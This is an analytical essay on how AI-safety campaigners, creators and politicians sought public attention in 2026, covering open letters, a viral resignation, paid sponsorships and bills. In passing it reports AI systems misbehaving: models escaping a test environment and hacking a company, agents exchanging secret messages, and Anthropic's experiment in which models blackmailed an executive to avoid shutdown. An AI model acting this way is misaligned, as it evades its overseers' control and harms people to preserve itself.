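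Nobody has shown that Leo changed a law, or even many Catholics' opinions. He has advantages over an actor who signs a letter, because he can repeat the message for years through an organisation with clergy in almost every country, and Catholics expect a pope to speak about war, work and family life. His conflict with the administration could weaken his influence among Republicans. Pollsters could check by comparing the views of Catholic and other Republicans before and after he speaks.

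### Unions and churches

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which relied on organisations instead of famous individuals. Its central demand was that AI should serve people and not replace them. More than 40 organisations endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

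Organisations like these can mobilise their members, and their staff can keep visiting legislators after the news coverage stops. They also disagree about a great deal, so a shared declaration is limited to general principles, and the teachers' union and the Christian leaders may find it harder to agree on a bill.

The declaration brought together groups that often compete for attention. Its endorsers included PauseAI, the Institute for Family Studies, the Seismic Foundation and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president complained the next month about polarisation between AI safety and its opponents. The Institute for Family Studies and the Seismic Foundation have also published surveys on AI, which should be read with their campaigning in mind.

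It is too early to credit the declaration with any law. Its effect would also be hard to isolate, because a month earlier the institute had launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Any later rise in support for regulation could be due to the campaign's advertisements.

### The employees' request

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competitive pressure would keep any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no way to slow everyone down at once.

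The 1,386 signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Only 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement by November 2025. By 28 July 2026, the new statement had 533 signatures from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Its milder request probably explains much of the difference. It was also safer for employees to sign a statement that their bosses had signed, and nine months of rapid progress may have changed some minds. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July did so anonymously.

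These signers could judge far better than an actor how close AI was to automating research. They also had more money at stake, since an agreement to slow everyone down might protect the leading companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted laboratories to start designing ways to do this before the government got involved, which would be a good test of their sincerity. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

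The industry also made a very different request to Washington that month. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, against restricting models that anyone can download and modify. Google and OpenAI signed it as companies, and Anthropic did not. Supporting such models does not strictly contradict wanting a way to slow automated research, but models that anyone can download are harder to control. An official might reasonably give more weight to a company's formal position than to its employees' personal views.

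President Trump still opposed a slowdown in December. By then several company leaders had called for one, so the employees may have had more influence on their employers than on the government. It is equally possible that the leaders, some of whom had signed in July, already favored a slowdown.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, a group of academics, campaigners and technology founders declared that it was "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that served its own interests, and warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety publicised the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) and said it had joined the coalition behind the statement.

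Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, highlighted the Nobel and Turing prizewinners among the signers, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who argues for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon signed alongside Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Both could sign because the statement condemned a company without proposing any government policy. The signers would have given lawmakers opposite answers if asked what legislation to pass.

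Some signers also had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on the downloadable models that Anthropic had declined to defend in July. The accusations could still be true, but the signatures are weaker evidence for them than Anthropic's own documents, which anyone can check for changes to its pledges. Babuschkin, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben had all signed the 2023 extinction statement with Amodei, so people who shared his fear of AI could still oppose his company.

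About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). The statement did not stop the share sale. Ten days after the statement's release, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that was losing allies in the safety movement. Those allies had been leaving for their own reasons, and the statement may only have made the split easier to see. The statement's effect on investors is hard to estimate because Anthropic had no public share price beforehand.

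### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A little-known researcher's resignation post reached a far larger audience than many open letters signed by famous people. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 100 million views by the next day, and Fortune (2026) put the total at over 150 million on 10 September.

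X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and the same person can be counted more than once. The claim in another Fortune report (2026) that Coxon had reached 100 million people was therefore wrong. Comparisons with other posts on X are safer. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about 1 million views in 48 hours, although The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million.

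Seniority can't explain the difference, since Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Coxon had not uncovered a scandal either. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also stresses that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, not fake.

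Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Giving up that money makes him more credible than an executive whose warnings might raise the value of his company, although Coxon still had a stake in OpenAI. But he told Axios about the Anthropic shares when the post already had 115 million views, so that can't have caused its initial spread.

His colleagues' reaction better explains why the post spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found these responses more shocking than the resignation. Readers could no longer dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. But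 his colleagues may have replied because the post was already spreading. Hourly view counts would help show whether it spread faster after Hubinger's reply.

Lichtenberg also points to growing hostility to data centres. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction. Coxon's readers were more suspicious of AI companies than Leike's had been. This hostility explains the gap between Coxon and Sharma less convincingly, because Sharma posted just as opinion was turning. The explanation also assumes that people angry about electricity bills would take an interest in the risk of extinction. The summer's cyber incidents, which Coxon cited as evidence of the danger, seem at least as likely to have prepared his audience.

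Chance could account for much of the rest, because small advantages grow quickly when people share a post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people see a post at first, and that each round of viewers brings in 1.2 times as many new ones. After 20 more rounds, the post has about 6.8 million views. If each round brings in 1.4 times as many, it has about 88 million. Raising the rate by a sixth multiplies the audience by about 13. A better opening sentence, an early share by a popular account or a modest increase in public suspicion might be enough to raise the rate that much. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't show that his argument was many times more persuasive than Leike's.

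Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Cruz's reaction is more significant because he was not an obvious ally of AI safety campaigners. Sanders was already working on legislation, so the post did not prompt it. The UN human rights chief also demanded stronger guarantees on AI safety that week, though that may have had nothing to do with Coxon.

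The Fortune journalist who reported the 150 million views complained that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do next, a weakness the employees' letter in July did not have. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, argued that the discussion should move to who would oversee the companies. Coxon made AI the subject of the week in Congress, but lawmakers still had to decide what they wanted to do, and the session's Republican leaders passed no restrictions.

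## Cases: online creators

Jacob Coxon worked on the wording of his resignation post with friends and arranged for people to repost it, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a hostile account of AI campaigning by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Even so, the post's reach surprised him. Campaigners can't count on a post spreading that far, so many of them pay for a place on channels that already have an audience.

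ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying online creators than through its own YouTube channel. In spring 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had together drawn just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on Hank Green's SciShow got 1.8 million.

### What creators agree to

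A sponsor like ControlAI pays for a single video on its subject. AI safety groups have mostly approached science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, which has over 20 million subscribers. Some of these creators' videos predict disaster, while others explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways.

Grants pay for larger projects. If the Future of Life Institute's media fund spent its planned $100,000 a month for a year, its 30 projects would have received an average of $40,000 each.

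Fellowships take more of a creator's time. About a dozen people finished the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, including former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about novels. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects until the programme ended. In 2025 Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed a more demanding version, with 20 paid fellows working full-time for three months.

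The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign, which has a budget of up to $8 million, also pays for individual posts. Huxiu describes a page where the public relations firm People First recruits builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, who don't need a large following. Recruits write a post within a set framework, revise it, publish it and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. Huxiu regards this as manufacturing public opinion. Teachers who believe what they post are still giving their own opinions, though the campaign chooses which teachers to pay.

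### Team Human

Creators who sign a joint statement need to give only their names and perhaps a sentence about why they signed. In the week before 8 October 2026, the Center for AI Safety launched three initiatives to mobilise public voices, including creators and the music industry. Its newsletter that month, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. On its website, *#TeamHuman*, the campaign claims the support of creators with more than 300 million subscribers.

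Visitors can add their names and postcodes. The campaign sends each signature to the signer's representative, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. Signing gives viewers something to do straight away, which DiCaprio's Oscar speech did not. The statement doesn't name a bill, though the website lists proposals to track AI chips and create an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy.

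The creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines, whose channel has 7.7 million subscribers, cited the AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company in July. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. A global slowdown might help with all three concerns, whereas a law requiring chatbots to label their output might satisfy Hoyos but do nothing about escaping models.

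The 300 million figure adds up the subscribers of separate channels, so someone who subscribes to both Kurzgesagt and MinuteEarth, which make similar animated science videos, counts twice. The four largest channels account for half the total, with 149.9 million subscribers, and Mark Rober alone has 83.1 million of those. Some channels, such as Preston's, which covers computer games, probably have many subscribers too young to vote. A subscriber may also never learn that a creator signed if the creator's name appears only on the campaign website.

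### Views and people persuaded

Views are a better measure than subscribers because each view means someone played the video, but the number of people persuaded could be far smaller. Suppose, with invented rates, that the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views came from 1.5 million people, that half of them watched long enough to hear the argument, and that 2% of those changed their minds because of it. The episode would have persuaded 15,000 people. If a quarter of them lived in the United States, that would be about nine people in each congressional district.

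A member of Congress would hardly notice nine people unless they phoned the office. The episode could still be worth its price if one of them was a congressional aide, or if many viewers who were already worried started talking about it.

The same caution applies to the 5.8 million views of the trailer for *The AI Doc*. If the trailer lasts two and a half minutes and everyone watched all of it, they spent 14.5 million minutes on it. An audience of 145,000 would spend as long watching a 100-minute film, and would also hear the argument at length, with some of the replies to it. But people who choose to sit through a documentary about AI are more likely to care about the subject already, whereas the trailer can reach someone who was looking for something else.

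### The price of a minute

In 2025 Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by how much attention a dollar buys. The basic calculation is:

Minutes watched = views × length of video × share of the video watched

Cost per minute = total cost ÷ minutes watched

Abramovitch applied this to Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Miles had received roughly $300,000 in recorded grants over three years, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in all. Viewers watched 33% of each video on average, for a total of about 31.6 million minutes. That comes to 3.2 cents a minute, or about 32 minutes per dollar.

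Both the cost and the 33% are estimates. One creator replied that viewers watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts. Miles's videos are much shorter than most podcasts, so 12% is probably too low for him, but it shows how sensitive the result is:

| Assumptions | Minutes watched | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 33% watched, $1 million cost | 31.6 million | 3.2 cents |
| 12% watched, $1 million cost | 11.5 million | 8.7 cents |
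| 33% watched, recorded grants only | 31.6 million | 0.9 cents |

The last row understates the cost because it treats most of Miles's work as free. Even the highest cost is below the 12 cents a minute that Abramovitch estimated for promoting an existing video through YouTube adverts. Paying people the average world income of $6 an hour to watch would cost 10 cents a minute.

Abramovitch then adjusted the minutes for how important the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much the funder agreed with that message. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because three people had told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Multiplying by 12 turns 32 minutes per dollar into about 380.

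Abramovitch concluded that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Comparing that with the 8 unadjusted minutes a dollar buys in YouTube adverts makes the channels look better than they are. The weights also depend heavily on personal judgement. Abramovitch suggested that the weight for the audience would normally range from 0.1 to 100, and the weight for how well a video conveys its message from 0.01 to 10, so one minute of viewing could count a million times as much as another.

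Disagreements about the raw data mattered too. When Abramovitch posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, after a well-known charity evaluator, the creator with the podcasts objected to his own score of 18 adjusted minutes per dollar for short videos. He said it undercounted his viewing time by a factor of about ten. He also put the cost at $8,000, for four weeks of funded work, instead of $24,000. With his corrections the score was 389. Abramovitch stood by the higher cost, and raised it to $26,000, because the creator had worked unpaid for another nine weeks. The figures imply these results:

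| Viewing time | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | $24,000 | 18 |
| Abramovitch's estimate | $8,000 | 54 |
| Creator's figure | $26,000 | about 120 |
| Creator's figure | $8,000 | 389 |

Abramovitch has the better argument about cost, since a creator can't work unpaid forever, but the creator presumably knows his own viewing figures better. That would make 120, nearly seven times the original score, the most reasonable of the four.

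*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the analysis, argues that viewing time, however cheap, is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Career changes, calls to lawmakers and donations would be more relevant, but they are rarer and harder to trace to a video. Abramovitch accepted that the results should not cause large shifts in funding, and that they described the average effect of money already spent, not the effect of spending more.

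### Creators on the industry's side

Groups that oppose strict AI rules buy attention in much the same way. One is Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes at length from *Wired*'s investigation of Build American AI's influencer campaign. *Wired*'s reporter, Taylor Lorenz, learned of the campaign when the marketing agency SM4 invited her to take part.

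In sample lines for the campaign's $5,000 TikTok videos, the speaker worried that China would get her children's data and take American jobs, and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Build American AI had started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and planned to add political commentators, business leaders and men. These creators' audiences had little reason to expect a message from a super PAC whose backers include technology investors.

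Megan Linke, who posts about family and children's sport, told her followers that AI helped her stay organised and that it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson told 412,000 Instagram followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and jobs. Both labelled their posts as adverts, but neither named the advertiser.

According to Huxiu, Leading the Future still had $51 million in cash in April 2026, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network OpenAI-funded in its headline. OpenAI says it gave no company money and has no organisational link to the super PAC. The headline goes too far on that point, but followers of Linke and Madson might still have wanted to know about Brockman's backing.

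A one-minute TikTok at $5,000 would need about 158,000 full views to match the 3.2 cents a minute for Miles's channel. A popular creator could reach that number, but nobody has published the campaign's viewing figures.

AI companies also pay creators directly, and some of these deals are much larger. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft and Google had paid individual creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. The figures come from one anonymous source. A $600,000 deal would cover six months of the Future of Life Institute's media fund. Megan Lieu, who posts about business, said her biggest sponsorship had been with Anthropic, and that her largest contracts with any client were usually around $30,000. These deals promote products rather than positions on regulation, but a viewer who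 has watched months of cheerful videos about an AI assistant may be less receptive to a warning about the company that makes it.

### Payment and scripts

On 5 September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube following, released a video about an offer she had turned down. By her account, a lobbying group that wouldn't name its funder offered her a high fee to say that AI would destroy humanity. The group had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look. She complained that people were also buying optimistic messages about AI, and that most such deals were never disclosed.

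Outsiders can't identify the group from her account, so they can't check the details or tell whether other creators received the same terms. If her account is accurate, the script is a more serious problem than the fee, because viewers follow Hossenfelder for her judgement and she would have been using her reputation to support somebody else's judgement.

In 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a physics blogger replied that the offer, which the blogger assumed came from effective altruists, would have been reasonable for a different kind of YouTuber. Government agencies and foundations have long paid for educational television such as *Sesame Street*, and nobody minds, because its makers teach settled facts. People who are followed for their own assessments need to be more careful about money. The blogger admitted that it isn't always obvious which group a YouTuber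 belongs to.

The comparison works for a video on how a language model is trained. It is much weaker for a video on whether AI will cause human extinction, because experts disagree and the funder has already taken a side. A science educator who accepts a grant for such a video is making a judgement, even if the channel's other videos have nothing to do with AI.

Hank Green took the money and defended his approach. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to help viewers understand AI by exposing them to a variety of views, and pointed to recent unsponsored interviews with people on several sides, including Senator Sanders. Those interviews and his own doubts about extinction are good evidence that ControlAI didn't buy his opinion. But the interviews were on his personal channel and the paid episode was on SciShow, so many SciShow viewers probably saw only the sponsored view.

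Refusing sponsorship would not have satisfied Green's critics. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) attacks his unsponsored interview with Nate Soares as a distraction from the real problems of AI. *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, a video about the sponsored episode, makes a similar complaint and disputes the episode's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project. Its maker calls the message industry propaganda, even though the sponsor wants to stop the industry from building superintelligence.

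### Disclosure and coordination

The maker of that video could investigate ControlAI because it was known to be the sponsor, a chance Linke's and Madson's followers did not have. For a disclosure to be useful, the creator would need to state in the video itself which organisation paid and whether it wrote or approved the script. A campaign has little reason to avoid naming the payer unless it expects viewers to distrust that organisation.

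Disclosure matters more when many creators post at once. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The job included recruiting creators and people who cut videos into clips, to "build the amplifier network". Huxiu presents this as an assembly line for fear. Organising people to share a message is ordinary publicity, but viewers who see ten creators give the same warning in a week may think they are hearing ten independent opinions. If all ten worked from one brief, their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single video, and the same applies to ten parents who all post that they have just learned about China.

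### "Blackmail" and "murder"

The best-known case of sensationalism among AI safety creators is Drew Spartz's video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which became a hit only after he put "murder" in the title. The new title probably helped, though YouTube may also have started recommending the video for other reasons. Showing each title to a random half of viewers would have measured the title's effect.

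Spartz probably took the word from a more extreme test in Anthropic's research, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. The larger problem is that both titles omit the conditions under which the models misbehaved. Two of the 16 models resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, but only after the researchers had closed off almost every acceptable alternative. No model resorted to blackmail when it faced no threat of shutdown and no conflict with the company's goals. Anthropic also said that it had never seen such behaviour in real use.

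A title is too short to include those conditions, so it is fair to judge the video by whether it explains them early enough for most viewers to hear. If people watch a third of a video on average, many will miss an explanation in the last five minutes.

Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Viewers could check the murder video against Anthropic's paper, but they have no such source for an invented takeover, so they have to rely on Spartz to tell them which parts are based on evidence.

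## Cases: politicians who took up AI

Creators can ask their viewers to write to a politician, but the politician decides whether to act. Politicians may take up AI because voters demand it, donors want it, an accident happened, an expert explained the danger in person, or the issue fits something they already believe. They would rather credit voters and experts than donors, so the order of events is a better guide to their reasons than their own accounts.

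### Bernie Sanders

Sanders started from his long-held belief that billionaires have too much power over workers, and his October 2025 report was about jobs. He began talking about losing control of AI after meeting researchers. In November 2025 he appeared with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University. In Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*, he cites that event to explain why the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world no longer seemed so outrageous.

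In February 2026, he visited Yudkowsky and Soares and also met technology leaders in California. He then told a Stanford audience that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed of the coming change, Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’*. On 25 March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A draft of the bill begins its findings with warnings from experts and industry leaders rather than complaints from people who live near data centres.

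That spring Sanders held a panel with American and Chinese scientists. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that he complained the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of extinction, and that all four panellists agreed the best-known warnings were not overstated. Sanders had invited them, so their agreement is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. According to a reader's comment on *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, a panellist's account of one such event, the full recording was on the senator's YouTube channel, the kind of exposure that campaign groups pay creators for.

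On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It emphasizes the summer's accidents, including one in which OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. Those accidents probably affected the bill's timing, but Sanders had been calling for a slowdown for months.

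Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the usual one. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale, and opponents could attack the bill on those grounds without disputing that superintelligence is dangerous.

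On 16 September, Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties, trying to persuade them with the approach that had persuaded him. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards Tegmark told Fox that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), though he has campaigned for this for years and had reason to sound hopeful.

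The day before the briefing, Sanders had appeared at the same Washington event as Steve Bannon. They agreed about the danger, but Sanders wanted Congress to act and Bannon wanted President Trump to use executive powers (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

In his December speech Sanders also claimed the support of voters. He called the 46 local measures against data centres "an unmistakable message", Giella reports. Those votes came two months after he announced the bill, so they can't have prompted it. Donors probably didn't either, since he wants the AI industry's money out of politics. Gioino notes that Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions from January, which will let him hold hearings. But the Senate sent his bill to the Commerce Committee.

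### Ted Cruz and Donald Trump

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread. In TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), published the day after the post, Cruz says Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 20%. Cruz had heard this alarming estimate from someone he knew who builds AI. The post gave him an occasion to repeat it, but may not have changed his mind.

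IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction in Congress, says Cruz discussed catastrophic-risk legislation on *The View*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (2026) adds that he said Republicans were working on a bill of their own. Saying so on daytime television made it easier for other Republicans to raise the subject, but he gave up little by doing so, and Sanders's bill stayed in Cruz's committee.

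Other Republicans took up AI too. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked the Speaker to call a special session on it, and *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) describes a growing number of lawmakers asking for regulation. Some lawmakers had been uneasy well before Coxon resigned. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House meeting in April at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". At the same meeting, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared a company's use of AI to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

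Trump heard the same warnings but said that week that he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". A day later he insisted that he was not playing down the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). That may have been a response to criticism. But on 21 September he was again mocking predictions of doom and promising to press ahead with "super intelligence", as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports.

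Trump's stated reason for his position on AI is competition with China. Donors are another possible reason, because several of his major supporters also fund Leading the Future, the pro-AI super PAC network. Either reason would lead him to the same position, so his statements can't distinguish them, but his response to a credible Chinese offer to slow down together would. If China is his real concern, the offer should make him more willing to negotiate, but donors who want light regulation would still object.

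### British parliamentarians and Andy Burnham

ControlAI, which sponsored Hank Green's episode, also briefs lawmakers in private. According to its paper *Superintelligent AI*, more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones support its campaign. The group says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany since November 2024.

The page doesn't give the number of British lawmakers ControlAI contacted, so readers can't calculate the group's success rate from it. Even if the group had briefed every British and Canadian supporter, they would make up only about 155 of the 400, or 39%. The two houses of Parliament have around 1,400 members, so fewer than one in ten British lawmakers have signed. That is still a lot for a demand as strong as prohibiting superintelligence. The signers include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and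 Sir John Whittingdale, a former cabinet minister.

ControlAI partly credits the "thousands of messages" that lawmakers received from the public. Comparing the House of Lords with the Commons offers a way to separate the effect of the messages from that of the briefings, because peers have no constituents and never face an election. If the briefings mattered more, peers and MPs should have signed at about the same rate after a meeting. If the messages mattered more, MPs should have signed more often, especially those who received the most messages.

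On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

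It isn't clear what brought Burnham to the issue. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, but its count of briefings goes back to before he took office. Other possible influences are a year of AI accidents and a parliamentary committee's call in September for a British AI bill. Burnham wants international principles to come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). A promise to keep humans in control is much easier for governments to accept than the ban that ControlAI's supporters backed.

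### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

Alarm about AI also reached the top of politics in China, which has no competitive national elections or super PACs. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

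Chinese officials look to journals like *Qiushi* to learn which ideas the leadership will tolerate, whereas American politicians test ideas in interviews and polls. The essay could therefore widen what Chinese officials can safely say. Zaller's theory, in which elites move first, fits this better than any theory that starts with voters. The essay doesn't show whether the leadership was persuaded, or by what. The journal's editors may have had foreign readers in mind, since sounding responsible helps a country that wants a larger part in writing global rules.

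Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. If the resulting rules limit the most advanced models, that would suggest the warning was more than diplomacy. Campaigners elsewhere can already use the essay to answer the claim that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The clearest test of AI as an issue in an American election was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer, had written the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people (Newsday, 2026). Leading the Future opposed the original bill, accepted a weaker version that became law, and then tried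 to keep Bores out of Congress.

Groups that favoured AI regulation came to his aid. News outlets counted the money differently:

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | For Micah Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday, before the vote | Over $10 million, with $3.5 million more pledged | $7.6 million | Not given |
| NOTUS, primary night | About $13 million | About $8 million | $10 million |
| Rogelberg, three days later | $19 million | $8 million | $10 million |

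NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts only the Public First network on Bores's side. Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* counts all the super PACs that favour AI safety, so its total is better. The $3.5 million from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, would explain only part of the difference. The $27 million in Rogelberg's headline leaves out the $10 million that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put toward supporting Lasher.

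Lasher won with 39% of the vote to about 35% for Bores. This was hardly a defeat for AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Brad Carson, the head of Public First, had said before the vote that "we win either way". If he was right, his side spent its money poorly. Rogelberg estimates that pro-safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections by late June, so about two thirds of it went on one race between two candidates who mostly agreed about AI.

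Lasher also had advantages that had nothing to do with AI. He was expected to win, and the governor and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported him. He campaigned on housing and affordability. Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and John F. Kennedy's grandson, came a distant third despite his fame.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores' $19 million of support could also explain the rise, as could undecided voters making up their minds, which often lifts candidates as a campaign goes on. But some of that support existed only because of the attacks. Larsen said he got involved because of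 threats to make examples of candidates, and Carson's committee was set up to oppose Leading the Future. The $8 million probably did make Bores better known, though much of its effect may have come through the larger sum spent in response.

The rescue also exposed Bores to attack. Schlossberg told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and other rivals called him a pawn. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. Leicht had expected visible funding to do this kind of damage. Although Bores had a strong record of his own on AI, his opponents could still present him as somebody else's candidate.

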